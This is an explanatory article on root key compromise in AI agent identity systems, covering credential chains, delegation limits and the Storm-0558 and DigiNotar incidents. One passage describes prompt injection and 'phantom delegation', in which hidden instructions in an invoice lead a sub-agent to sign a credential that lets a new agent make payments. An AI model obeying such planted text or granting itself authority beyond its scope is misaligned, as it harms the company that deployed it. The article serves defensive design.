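# Root key compromise in AI agent systems: offline root keys, issuance logs and emergency halts

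## Keys, certificates and the credentials agents carry

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and services, such as filing a ticket, querying a database or paying a supplier. Before a service carries out an action, it has to establish which agent is asking and whether that agent is allowed to do it. The agent presents a credential, which is signed data that the service can check. Another party has to vouch for the credential's signer, and another for that party, until the chain ends at a single key, the root key. Root key compromise means someone other than the rightful owner can sign with that key. The cryptography is decades old and comes from web security and company sign-in systems. Its use for AI agents is recent, and in late 2026 the standards written specifically for agents are still drafts.

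### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair is two linked values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the message and the private key to compute a short string of data, called the signature, and attaches it to the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key made the signature and that the message has not changed since. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key.

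Verifying a signature shows only that it was made with the matching private key. It doesn't show who used the key or whether the owner meant to sign, so a signature made with a stolen copy of the key passes the same check as the owner's.

A public key is a string of digits that doesn't identify its owner, so a certificate ties it to a name. The certificate is a small file containing the name, the public key, a validity period, often some limits on what the named party may do, and the issuer's signature. A token is similar but usually expires sooner, and it mainly grants permission. In the common format, the JSON Web Token, a few fields specify the agent, the user it acts for, the service that should accept the token, the permitted actions and the expiry time.

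Many tokens are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever presents them, as a cinema ticket does. A safer design puts the holder's public key inside the token and makes the holder sign each request with the matching private key. A thief who copies the token then can't use it without also having the private key.

The service that checks a credential is the verifier. It starts from a trust anchor, the public half of a root key, which an administrator installed in advance and the verifier accepts without proof. The root key rarely signs anything for an agent directly. It signs certificates for a few issuing keys, which are then used to sign agents' credentials. The signatures linking the trust anchor to an agent's credential make up the credential chain.

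Every credential in such a system should also have an expiry time, after which verifiers refuse it. Designers make agent credentials short-lived because expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, even if nobody notices the theft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, the body that writes most internet standards), calls short lifetimes an alternative to explicit revocation, which means declaring a credential invalid before it expires.

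The same draft has a rule specific to agents, which is that the language model must never have access to the credentials. An agent consists of a model and the ordinary program around it, and the program should hold the credentials. Text that a model reads can make it disclose whatever it has seen, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Delegation from one agent to another

Long tasks usually involve several agents. An orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, might process a month's supplier invoices by starting one sub-agent to read them and another to match them with orders. The quick solution is to give each sub-agent a copy of the orchestrator's credential, but then the logs record every action under the same name, and the invoice reader can pay suppliers. With delegation, each sub-agent instead gets a new signed credential in its own name, which covers only the part of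 the orchestrator's authority that its job requires.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, use the term scope attenuation for the governing rule that every hop from one agent to the next must narrow the set of permitted actions. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, puts the rule in a form that a program can check. A child credential may not reach more sensitive resources than its parent or make requests at a higher rate, and the AI models it allows must be a subset of those its parent allows. It must also permit strictly fewer further hops than its parent, which limits the length of the chain. An agent whose credential permits three further hops can have at most three generations of agents beneath it. In Zhou's scheme, agents can also certify only other agents, not people or companies.

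If agents can delegate more authority than they hold, an attacker can exploit this. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions, and the sub-agent that reads it obeys them and signs a credential that lets a new agent make payments. Zhou calls this attack phantom delegation. Every signature in the resulting chain is genuine, because the real sub-agent's key made the last one, so a verifier that checks only signatures will miss the attack. To catch it, the verifier also has to compare the limits at every link and refuse any child with more authority than its parent.

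Narrowing a credential's scope limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't prevent misuse within that scope. Two other common protections, short-lived credentials and proxies, also don't stop a hijacked agent from abusing access it legitimately has, according to Vinay Thakker of the firm KloudStax in a Help Net Security interview, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). A proxy here is a separate program that attaches a credential to the agent's request so that the agent never holds it.

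### What agent systems use in late 2026

Most of the credentials agents carry were designed for people or ordinary software. OAuth 2.0 is the framework behind the screens where a user can let one application see data in another. The agent identifies itself to an authorisation server, the user approves the access if the data is their own, and the server returns an access token for the agent to present. Some tokens contain everything the verifier needs, while others require it to query the authorisation server to check that they are still valid.

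Token exchange extends this to longer sequences of calls. A program gives the server the token it received and gets back a new one for the next service, so it never forwards the original to that service. A related draft specification, transaction tokens, ties the token to a single operation. In an example from Kasselman and colleagues, an attacker who finds an ordinary access token in a log file can start a new transaction with a larger amount. A transaction token would not allow this, because the issuer's signature covers the amount. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth works well for simple delegation, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several hops.

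SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) identifies running programs, or workloads, by giving each one a name within a trust domain, roughly the set of systems that share a root. An issuing service gathers evidence about the program, such as the platform it runs on and how it was deployed, then provides a short-lived certificate or token without human involvement. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with the IETF's related WIMSE work on workload identity, as ready for production, a rating they give no other entry in their comparison. They add that it covers identity and leaves authorisation to other systems. A verifier can confirm that a known process is calling but can't tell what it will do next.

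Agents from different organisations can find each other through agent cards, files that describe what an agent offers and how to reach it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets publishers sign these cards so that readers can detect tampering. As of April 2026, according to the same survey, the protocol left all decisions about identity and authorisation to other systems, so a signed card protected an agent's description but did not grant the agent access to anything. The Model Context Protocol, which is widely used to connect agents to tools, had added support for OAuth by then but kept identity itself out of scope.

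The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, is the most direct attempt to put these parts together. They define no new protocol. Each agent gets exactly one workload identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name, and a short-lived credential bound to it. The agent uses that credential to obtain OAuth tokens. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the text, and by early September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced the version submitted in July. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the subject, but the IETF has not yet approved a standard.

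In the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The project began in February, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, put forward a concept paper for comment. About 650 responses came in by email, according to NIST's Ryan Galluzzo, whom Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* also quotes as saying that standards are normally more mature when NIST starts this kind of work. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply well beyond agents. On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with three co-authors, followed with ten design principles. They would have every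 agent be an identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and revocable access and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet all ten, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports, and the practice guide with worked implementations is still to come. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, remains open for comments. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

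Many agents carry a static API key, a long random string that a service checks against its own list and that often stays valid until someone cancels it. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures according to which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures are second-hand and should not be treated as precise, but other sources describe the same practice. An API key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, as NIST's *Back to the Future* observes, and some services accept nothing else. However, it does not prove who is using it, tends to give access to far more than the task needs, and ends up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agent identity. An API key also has no certificate chain linking it to a root key, so nothing that happens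 to the root changes whether the service accepts it.

### An example company

The example from here on is a made-up company with one root key and four issuing keys. It runs 200 orchestrators, 50 for each issuing key, and each orchestrator has 50 sub-agents, for 10,000 sub-agents in total. Each orchestrator signs its own sub-agents' tokens. The last column of the table assumes that all agents run continuously and renew each credential only when it expires. Real systems renew a little early, so they sign somewhat more credentials.

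| Holder | Number | Credential | Signed with | Valid for | New signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing key | 4 | Certificate | Root key | 1 year | 4 a year |
| Orchestrator | 200 | Certificate | An issuing key | 24 hours | 200 a day |
| Sub-agent | 10,000 | Token | Its orchestrator's key | 15 minutes | 960,000 a day |

The example company has a simpler key structure than most real companies. Its single chain resembles the tree of certificates in Zhou's design, which was tested on groups of 5 to 20 agents. In many OAuth deployments, a central server signs all the tokens and publishes its public key for verifiers to fetch. That server's key then serves much of the purpose that is divided among the root, the issuing keys and the orchestrators in the example.

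Suppose sub-agent 23, working under orchestrator 117, reads supplier invoices. At 10:07 it asks the company's document store for a file. With the request it sends its token, the certificate of orchestrator 117 and the certificate of issuing key 3. The document store is the verifier and holds only the trust anchor in advance.

1. It reads the token. Orchestrator 117 issued it at 10:00, so it runs until 10:15. It is meant for the document store and permits reading files in the invoice folder, which covers the request.
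2. The token contains sub-agent 23's public key. With it the store checks the signature on the request itself, which confirms that the sender holds the matching private key and has not merely copied the token.
3. From the certificate of orchestrator 117 the store takes the orchestrator's public key and checks the signature on the token. It also compares limits. The orchestrator may read and write in the invoice folder and may create one further generation of agents. The sub-agent may only read and may create none, so its authority has shrunk as it should.
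4. The orchestrator's certificate began at 06:00 and has almost 20 hours left. The store checks its signature with the public key in the certificate of issuing key 3, and confirms that the orchestrator's limits fall within those of the issuing key.
5. The certificate of issuing key 3 is five months old and valid for a year. The store checks its signature with the trust anchor.
6. If the company publishes a list of revoked credentials, the store looks for these three on it. Then it releases the file.

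A request is refused if any check fails, including when a certificate further up the chain has expired. If orchestrator 117 signs a 15-minute token at 05:55 the next morning, the token stops working at 06:00, when the orchestrator's certificate expires, unless the orchestrator has renewed its certificate by then and the sub-agent sends the new one. The checks are fast enough to repeat for every request, as Zhou measured about 97 microseconds for a verification in the basic version of that scheme.

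None of this used the root's private key. The company last used it five months ago, to certify issuing key 3. Between signings, the key can stay in a switched-off hardware security module, a device built never to release the keys it holds. The store used only the root's public key, which an administrator had copied onto the machine the day the company set up the store. The store had no way to verify that public key, because no higher key has signed it.

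## Why every credential depends on the root key

The document store could check everything about sub-agent 23's request, but it had no way to check its own trust anchor, the root public key. Anyone who holds the matching private key can exploit this.

### The argument in steps

1. A verifier accepts a credential when a chain of valid signatures leads from its trust anchor to that credential, with every date current and every limit respected.
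2. A valid signature doesn't show who used the private key.
3. The trust anchor is an input to the check. The verifier compares each certificate with the one above it, and there is nothing above the anchor to compare it with.
4. Whoever can sign with the root key can therefore certify a new issuing key with any name and any limits, then use that key to sign whatever comes below it.
5. The verifier accepts the result, because the chain is complete and every signature in it is valid.

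Suppose a thief has copied the example company's root key. On their own laptop, the thief generates three key pairs and signs certificates for "issuing key 5" and "orchestrator 201", then a token that lets a new sub-agent pay any account. The company's payment service has the same trust anchor as the document store, so these credentials pass its usual checks. The thief could also put the name of the real orchestrator 117 on the certificate, and the logs would then attribute the thief's actions to that orchestrator. A list of revoked credentials won't catch the forgery, because the company can only list credentials it knows about.

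This conclusion holds for verifiers that check only signatures and limits. If the payment service has its own ceiling on transfers, that ceiling still applies. If the service looks up every token in the issuer's database, it will find no entry for the forged one. Both checks help because neither relies on the credential chain.

Rules that only narrow authority don't help. Zhou's rule that a child credential may never exceed its parent is one of these. Write A₀ for the set of actions that the starting grant allows, and A₁ to Aₙ for the sets left after each delegation. The rule guarantees that

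A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ

so the last agent can't do anything that A₀ left out. An attacker who signs the starting grant can put every action into A₀. The rule still holds, but it no longer excludes anything.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) analyses a system that attaches signed evidence to each action, from a root grant down to the service that carries the action out. It proves that if ordinary steps keep or reduce authority and only verified grants add any, then no sequence of text generation, summarising or protocol translation can create authority that the root and the grants lacked. The paper states that this guarantee can't secure a starting point the attacker chose. A thief with a grant issuer's key can write an over-broad grant, and the guarantee is lost unless the operators remove or revoke that key. A thief can do much less with the key of an ordinary stage, such as the adapter that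 translates an approved action into the form a service expects. That key lets the thief sign the adapter's output but not start a chain, issue a grant or pose as another stage.

Zheng and Yang's prototype blocked all 2,560 simulated attacks. When they switched off its checks on the root, 16 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting became exploitable again. But the simulated attackers either signed with a key that the system didn't accept as a root or asked for more than the real grant allowed. None of them held a trusted root key, because the threat model assumes those keys are safe, so blocking every attack is no evidence of how the prototype would handle a stolen root key.

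### Damage at each level of the example company

The table compares thefts from the example company under two assumptions. The certificate of issuing key 3 lets that key name only orchestrators 101 to 150, and a program has to pass fresh checks to renew a credential, so a thief can't get a new credential with a stolen key alone. The last column counts the genuine agents that need new credentials after the repair.

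| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Time until expiry ends it | Who can repair it | Agents affected by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 23's key and token | Read invoices under that agent's name | Up to 15 minutes | Orchestrator 117, by refusing a new token | 1 |
| Orchestrator 117's key | Invent sub-agents that read and write invoices | Up to 24 hours | The holders of issuing key 3 | 51 |
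| Issuing key 3 | Impersonate orchestrators 101 to 150 and invent sub-agents for them | Up to 1 year | The holders of the root key | 2,550 |
| Root key | Impersonate or invent any agent | No limit while verifiers keep the anchor | Administrators, at every verifier | 10,200 |

Expiry is the main protection against theft at the bottom of the chain. But issuing key 3's current certificate is valid for another seven months, so the company depends on noticing if that key is stolen.

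If someone steals an issuing key, the name limits in its certificate determine which names the thief can issue valid certificates for. If the root key had certified issuing key 3 without name limits, the thief could sign a certificate for orchestrator 12, which normally gets its certificates from issuing key 1, and the document store would accept it. If the certificate for issuing key 3 also had no limits on permissions, the thief could do nearly everything that someone with a stolen root key could.

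An issuing key is also easier to replace than the root key. The company can take its root key out of storage, sign an order cancelling issuing key 3 and certify a replacement, while every verifier keeps the anchor it already has. There is no higher key with which to sign an order cancelling the root, so administrators have to change the anchor on each machine.

A name limit only works if the verifier enforces it. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested this in a simulated federation whose agents handled student records. In one attack, a certificate authority (an organisation's certificate-signing service) vouched for an organisation it didn't own. With no defences on, the attack failed in 75% of trials, but only because the AI models happened to refuse the request. Once the software compared the signer with the organisation named in the certificate, the attack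 failed every time. A fixed rule in code would be expected to do this, so the baseline is more useful because it shows how often the attack succeeded when only the model's judgement could stop it.

### Roots under other names

A key is effectively a root if verifiers accept its signature without requiring a signature from a higher key, even if it has a different name in the company's documents.

The central sign-in server that many companies use for their agents has such a key, usually called a token-signing key. Engineers may replace it often, but while its public half is on the server's published list, anyone who has the private half can sign a token for any user or agent the server covers. If the key is stolen, the provider can make it useless by removing it from the list, so controlling the list gives more power than holding the key. An attacker who can edit the list can add their own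 key instead of stealing one.

Agent registries similarly depend on a root key. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) specifies OpenAgenet, a registry where agents look up other agents and tools before connecting to them. A committee decides which operators may run parts of the registry and records its decisions on a blockchain. An operator needs both the committee's current approval and a credential from the registry's root service, which also signs accepted entries. The committee can therefore shut out a bad operator whose old credential is still valid, but it has no such control over the root service's own signatures. Xu acknowledges that users ultimately trust the root service, and that the blockchain record gives them no cryptographic way to tell whether the root service acted legitimately or its key was compromised.

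The effective root may be a cloud account login rather than a signing key. If a company runs its issuing service and its verifiers in one cloud account, anyone who controls the account's owner login, which Amazon Web Services calls the root user, can usually reconfigure the machines and replace the trust anchors stored on them. Locking the root key in a hardware module does little good if one password lets an intruder change which root the verifiers accept.

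### Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a Microsoft key to forge sign-in tokens and read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to Chinese state espionage. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts that reviewed major security incidents.

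Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its enterprise sign-in system replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to that manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for the age of active keys. In 2023, verifiers still accepted the 2016 key.

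A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft provided a single address listing the current public keys of both the consumer and enterprise systems. But it didn't adequately update the software libraries that applications used to check tokens. Some applications, including email, then accepted any key on the list without checking which system it belonged to. This flaw let the group into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, including those of government departments. It is the same kind of failure as an issuing key without name limits.

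The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. Its security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day the team received several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule its analysts had written to compare each application's mailbox access with its normal pattern, and the department contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

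Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised devices. On Microsoft's early advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices because they suspected that someone had taken tokens from the devices. On 26 June Microsoft found that the tokens had valid signatures from the 2016 key but hadn't come from its identity system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later reproduced the group's method of extracting email, but it couldn't reproduce the forged token because it didn't have the key.

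Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The group got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China R. Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, since the logs normally went back only 30 days.

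Microsoft disabled the key between 24 and 27 June; the review gives conflicting dates. After that, Microsoft's own systems signed nothing with it, so any new token with its signature had to be a forgery. Investigators used this to trace the group's activity. While the key was in normal use, they could not distinguish forged tokens from genuine ones by the signature.

How the group got the key remains unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was created and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably ended up in a file recording a signing system's crash in April 2021, and that the group had probably reached that file through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It told the Board so in November but didn't correct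 the public statement until 12 March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment through an operational error. When the review ended that month, Microsoft didn't know how or when the key had been stolen, and it had no logs that could show this. It therefore couldn't be sure that it had closed the route the group used, or that the group hadn't taken other keys.

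The victims were email users, but an agent's token from a central sign-in server goes through the same kind of check. The repair may be harder for agents. Microsoft ran both the sign-in system and the email service, so it could disable the key and fix the faulty check itself, but a company whose agents work at other firms can't update those firms' verifiers. Even in 2023, the stolen key could have given access to some outside applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in, although Microsoft was confident that the group had used it only for email.

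A provider can design its system so that a stolen signing key alone isn't enough to forge a working token. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Google relies as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them and checks against that database when someone presents them. A forged token fails this check even if its signature is valid, because the database has no record of it. The Board said this method isn't possible for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's sign-in.

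### Separate roots and designs without a shared root

Several proposals for agents reject the arrangement used so far, in which one root covers everyone, mainly because a single failure could affect everyone who relies on it. *From Newtonian to Relativistic IAM* (Page, Mitwicki and Pietrus, 2026) cites DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose 2011 compromise led browsers to reject every certificate it had issued, including the genuine ones.

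In the design by Nguyen and Husain, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, with no shared root above it. Partners exchange public keys before their agents start working together. Each authority may certify only its own organisation's agents, so a thief who steals one authority's key can't forge another organisation's agents. If a partner is compromised, the others can refuse its requests. But the thief can still forge any agent of the organisation whose key was stolen, and the design can't detect the theft. Nguyen and Husain haven't measured how long recovery takes.

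Separate roots also mean more keys to manage. In a federation of eight organisations, each has to install the keys of seven partners, which makes 56 installations if each organisation keeps a single list. A common root would need eight installations, one per organisation. If one organisation's root key is stolen, its seven partners all have to learn of the theft and remove the key.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes putting the responsible organisation's internet domain in the agent's name. Each organisation publishes its verification keys at a fixed address on that domain, and verifiers choose which domains to trust. A key stolen from one organisation gives no authority over another's agents. But the verifier fetches the keys over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, and normally relies on web certificates to know that it has reached the right domain. Those certificates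 depend on their own root keys. An attacker who takes over the domain could publish different keys there and would also control the list of revoked keys, which is kept on the same domain. Rodriguez tested the naming and lookup rules in a simulation on one machine, which did not cover fetching keys from a live domain.

Page and colleagues go furthest, with a design they call relational identity that has no shared root whose theft would affect everyone. Each person or organisation has an identifier computed from its own public key, so anyone can check that the two match without a registry. A signed log records every change of key, and the owner commits to the next key before it is needed. The advantage over an ordinary root is that someone who steals only the current key can't switch the identifier to a key of their own, while the owner can still move to the next one. Two parties begin by exchanging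 identifiers over any channel, even on a slip of paper, and check later messages against each other's logs, so whoever introduced them has no further role.

The company still has to start with the supplier's correct identifier. The mathematics can prove that a key controls an identifier, but not that the identifier belongs to the supplier the company means to pay. If an attacker swaps the slip of paper with the supplier's identifier for one with the attacker's own, every later check will succeed, because the attacker does control that identifier.

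| Design | What a verifier accepts without proof | Whose agents a thief with one top key can forge |
|---|---|---|
| One shared root | The root's public key | Everyone's |
| Separate authorities (Nguyen and Husain) | That each exchanged key came from the right partner | One organisation's |
| Keys on a domain (Rodriguez) | Its choice of domains, and the web's system for identifying them | One domain's |
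| Relational identity (Page and colleagues) | That the identifier came from the intended party | One party's, until the owner changes keys |

Separate roots limit how far a theft spreads, which is important for agents that work across companies, but every credential within a company still depends on that company's root key. Page and colleagues leave a detailed discussion of agents to later work, but they trace an agent's authority back through its delegations to a person, a company or a public body. On that account, the authority of all 10,000 sub-agents in the example company would start from the company's root key.

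The company could split its root too, by installing its four issuing keys as separate trust anchors on every verifier. With name limits, a stolen key would expose only a quarter of the company's agents. But each issuing key signs 50 orchestrator certificates a day, so the company couldn't keep it in a switched-off device as it does the root. The company would also have no higher key to cancel a stolen one, so administrators would have to remove that anchor from every verifier.

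## What counts as compromise of a root key

An attacker can steal a root key or get a root signature without taking the key, and a company can also lose its root key with no attacker involved. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, the US government's general guidance on cryptographic keys, defines compromise broadly. A key is compromised when whatever protects its secrecy, its integrity or its link to its owner fails, and the key can no longer provide the security it should. The 2025 draft revision keeps this definition, which covers situations that need very different repairs.

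### Five kinds of compromise

| What happened | What the attacker can do | Evidence left | Credentials signed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the key | Sign anything, anywhere, until verifiers drop the trust anchor | Traces of the theft, if any | In doubt, unless independent evidence dates them |
| Someone used the key without copying it | Sign anything while access to the signing device lasts | Records on the device and nearby computers, if the intruder couldn't alter them | In doubt, unless the records account for every signature |
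| Someone deceived or coerced an authorised signer | Get the particular signatures that the signer makes | A normal-looking entry in the signing record | Sound, except those the attacker obtained |
| The owner lost the key | Nothing | The next attempt to sign fails | Sound until they expire |
| The owner suspects compromise and can't rule it out | Unknown | Too little to settle the matter | In doubt, as with a copied key |

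The owner of a root key can't take back a stolen copy or see what the thief signs with it on another machine. The hacking group Storm-0558 had a Microsoft signing key, and Microsoft never found out when the group got it.

A hardware security module prevents copying but not misuse. Once its holders have activated a key, the module signs what the connected computer sends it, so an intruder who controls that computer doesn't need a copy. Cutting off the intruder stops new signatures, but the earlier ones stay valid. With a single signature, the example company's root could certify the intruder's own issuing key for ten years, and the intruder could keep signing agents' credentials elsewhere for that whole time.

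Deceiving a signer fits NIST's definition of compromise poorly, because the key stays secret, intact and in its owner's hands. In 2025, thieves tricked signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into approving a transfer that their screens misrepresented. The repair can be narrower than after a key theft. If the record contains what the key signed, and not just what the signers believed they were signing, the company can find the bad certificate, cancel it and keep its root. Unlike someone who signed under threat, who can report it once safe, a deceived signer may not know there is anything to report.

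NIST counts deletion of a key as a compromise of its integrity. If the example company lost its root key, all its agents would keep working at first, but the company couldn't certify a new issuing key or sign an order cancelling a stolen one. In seven months, issuing key 3's certificate would expire and 2,550 agents would stop. A missing device is more serious than a broken one because whoever has it may be able to use the key.

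Under NIST's glossary entry *Compromised state*, a key enters that state when its owner suspects or confirms a compromise. The DigiNotar case shows why suspicion alone should change how an owner treats the key.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for many Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the break-in. Their team at Fox-IT, a security firm that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011, copied the disks of 265 computers.

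| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into two public web servers that run outdated software |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the certificate servers |
| 2 July | First attempts to sign certificates |
| 10 July | First success, followed by 283 rogue certificates in one day |
| 18 July | The intruder creates 124 more |
| 19 July | A routine check at DigiNotar finds rogue certificates |
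| 20 July | Another 124 appear, the last that Fox-IT could identify |
| 4 August | Mass interception of Google traffic in Iran begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government publicly withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

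DigiNotar's certificate servers were in a room with a hand scanner, a PIN lock and double doors, but the intruder came in over the network. The servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder tunnelled through other machines in the company and operated them by remote desktop. Prins (2011) had reported in the interim findings, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that all of the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain. A single weak administrator password therefore gave access to them all. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder had taken over all eight servers.

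DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module. An employee activated a key by inserting a smartcard and entering a PIN, after which the certificate software could get signatures automatically. The intruder only needed the key to be active, so this was use without copying, the second case in the table. DigiNotar had no records of when its staff inserted the cards, and the module's logs were gone because it deleted them whenever someone switched it off.

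Fox-IT's investigators found indirect evidence that DigiNotar's keys had been active. A certificate authority publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, and it can sign that list only with an active key. Logs on six of the eight servers contained lists that the software had generated automatically. The keys used to sign them included the one for DigiNotar's main root, which browsers trusted directly. Fox-IT found no certificate that the intruder had demonstrably signed with the root key, but the intruder could have used it.

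Fox-IT counted 531 rogue certificates, issued in the names of Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and others. It recognised them by their conspicuous names, so it would probably have missed a rogue certificate in the name of an ordinary DigiNotar customer.

On 19 July, DigiNotar discovered the intruder through a check that compared the certificates issued with its administrative records. The check normally ran every day, but it had stopped working and staff had only just restored it. DigiNotar immediately revoked 128 certificates, then 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, and believed it had contained the incident. The total of 332 matches the number of rogue certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from the databases. Another 199 appeared in the logs but not in the databases. The logs didn't include their serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke them.

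One of those 199 was valid for every address ending in google.com. An attacker used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the directory servers that translate web addresses into network addresses. Many browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's online status service. Following the standard of the time, the service returned "good" for serial numbers missing from its records unless they had been revoked. It did so for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several can share an address and some old browsers never used the service. An additional check that Google had built into its Chrome browser for its own sites finally exposed the certificate.

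### Why doubt was enough

Fox-IT tied rogue certificates to six of DigiNotar's certificate authorities. It found no proof of misuse at the others, including the government's, but couldn't rule it out because the logging software ran on the same servers that the intruder controlled. The intruder had deleted database records, and someone had switched off logging on the server for government certificates for eight hours on the night of 2 July. Four servers also held 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Most may have belonged to rogue certificates, although software errors could also have produced some.

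A suspicious log entry could still be useful evidence, but the absence of one did not rule out misuse. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how the intruder could have left no trace by saving a copy of the database and logs, issuing certificates and then restoring the copy.

They also thought that the certificate software might be able to produce a rogue certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key, so even the oldest certificates were in doubt. On 1 September, at Fox-IT's suggestion, DigiNotar's status service began returning "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's records. This blocked the unidentified rogue certificates wherever software used the service, but a rogue certificate with a genuine serial number would still have passed.

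DigiNotar therefore had no reliable way to tell users which certificates to keep. The internet standard for certificates requires an authority to revoke everything it has issued if its key is compromised, and Fox-IT read this requirement as also applying when compromise is only suspected. The investigators cleared only the authority for retail payment terminals. The intruder had also taken over that authority's server and installed a password-cracking tool there, but the certificate software on it had logged no activity during the break-in. The decisive evidence was DigiNotar's statement that the smartcard for the authority's key had been in a vault throughout, where the intruder couldn't reach it remotely.

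Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, a statement by the maker of the Firefox browser, gave the unknown scope of the breach as one reason for removing DigiNotar permanently. Revoking the certificates took longer than removing DigiNotar from browsers. Its government certificates remained formally valid until 28 September and most of the rest until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using its own certificates after that, with extra precautions.

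An owner who is unsure whether a key has been compromised has more time to respond if an outsider keeps a reliable record of its use. On 31 March 2026 an automated process at OpenAI ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The process had access to the certificate for signing OpenAI's Mac applications. OpenAI judged from the order of events that the attacker probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but it treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). By default, macOS blocks applications that Apple hasn't notarised (approved). OpenAI reviewed the notarisations of software signed with its certificate and found no unexpected ones. Because new notarisations using the old certificate were blocked, OpenAI could give users about a month to update before it fully revoked that certificate.

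OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how, in May, malware on two employees' computers reached code repositories that contained signing certificates for several platforms and copied some credentials. The company found no misuse but replaced the certificates anyway. These certificates sign applications rather than agents' credentials. Apple's approval step has no standard equivalent for agents, so a company that wants the same assurance about its root key has to arrange an outside record before an incident.

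### Backdating

After a theft, a company can't use the dates in credentials to separate what it signed beforehand from what the thief signed later, because whoever signs a credential also chooses its date. Suppose someone copies the example company's root key on 3 March. In April the thief certifies a new issuing key and dates the certificate 10 January. A verifier that accepts any certificate from the root dated before 3 March will accept the forgery, and will keep accepting it until the following January if the thief chose the usual one-year validity.

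Only evidence from outside a signature can establish when it was made. In NIST's example, someone receives a signed message on day 1 and later learns that an attacker obtained the signing key on day 15. If the recipient has stored the message securely since day 1, they can still trust it. Other people have less reason to trust it, because the recipient might have obtained the key and altered the message.

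An independent timestamp lets other people check that a credential existed by a certain time. The owner sends a short fingerprint of the credential to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both with its own key. The thief in the example can't get a January timestamp in April without corrupting that service or stealing its key. The owner has to request the timestamp while the root is still safe, and verifiers have to check it.

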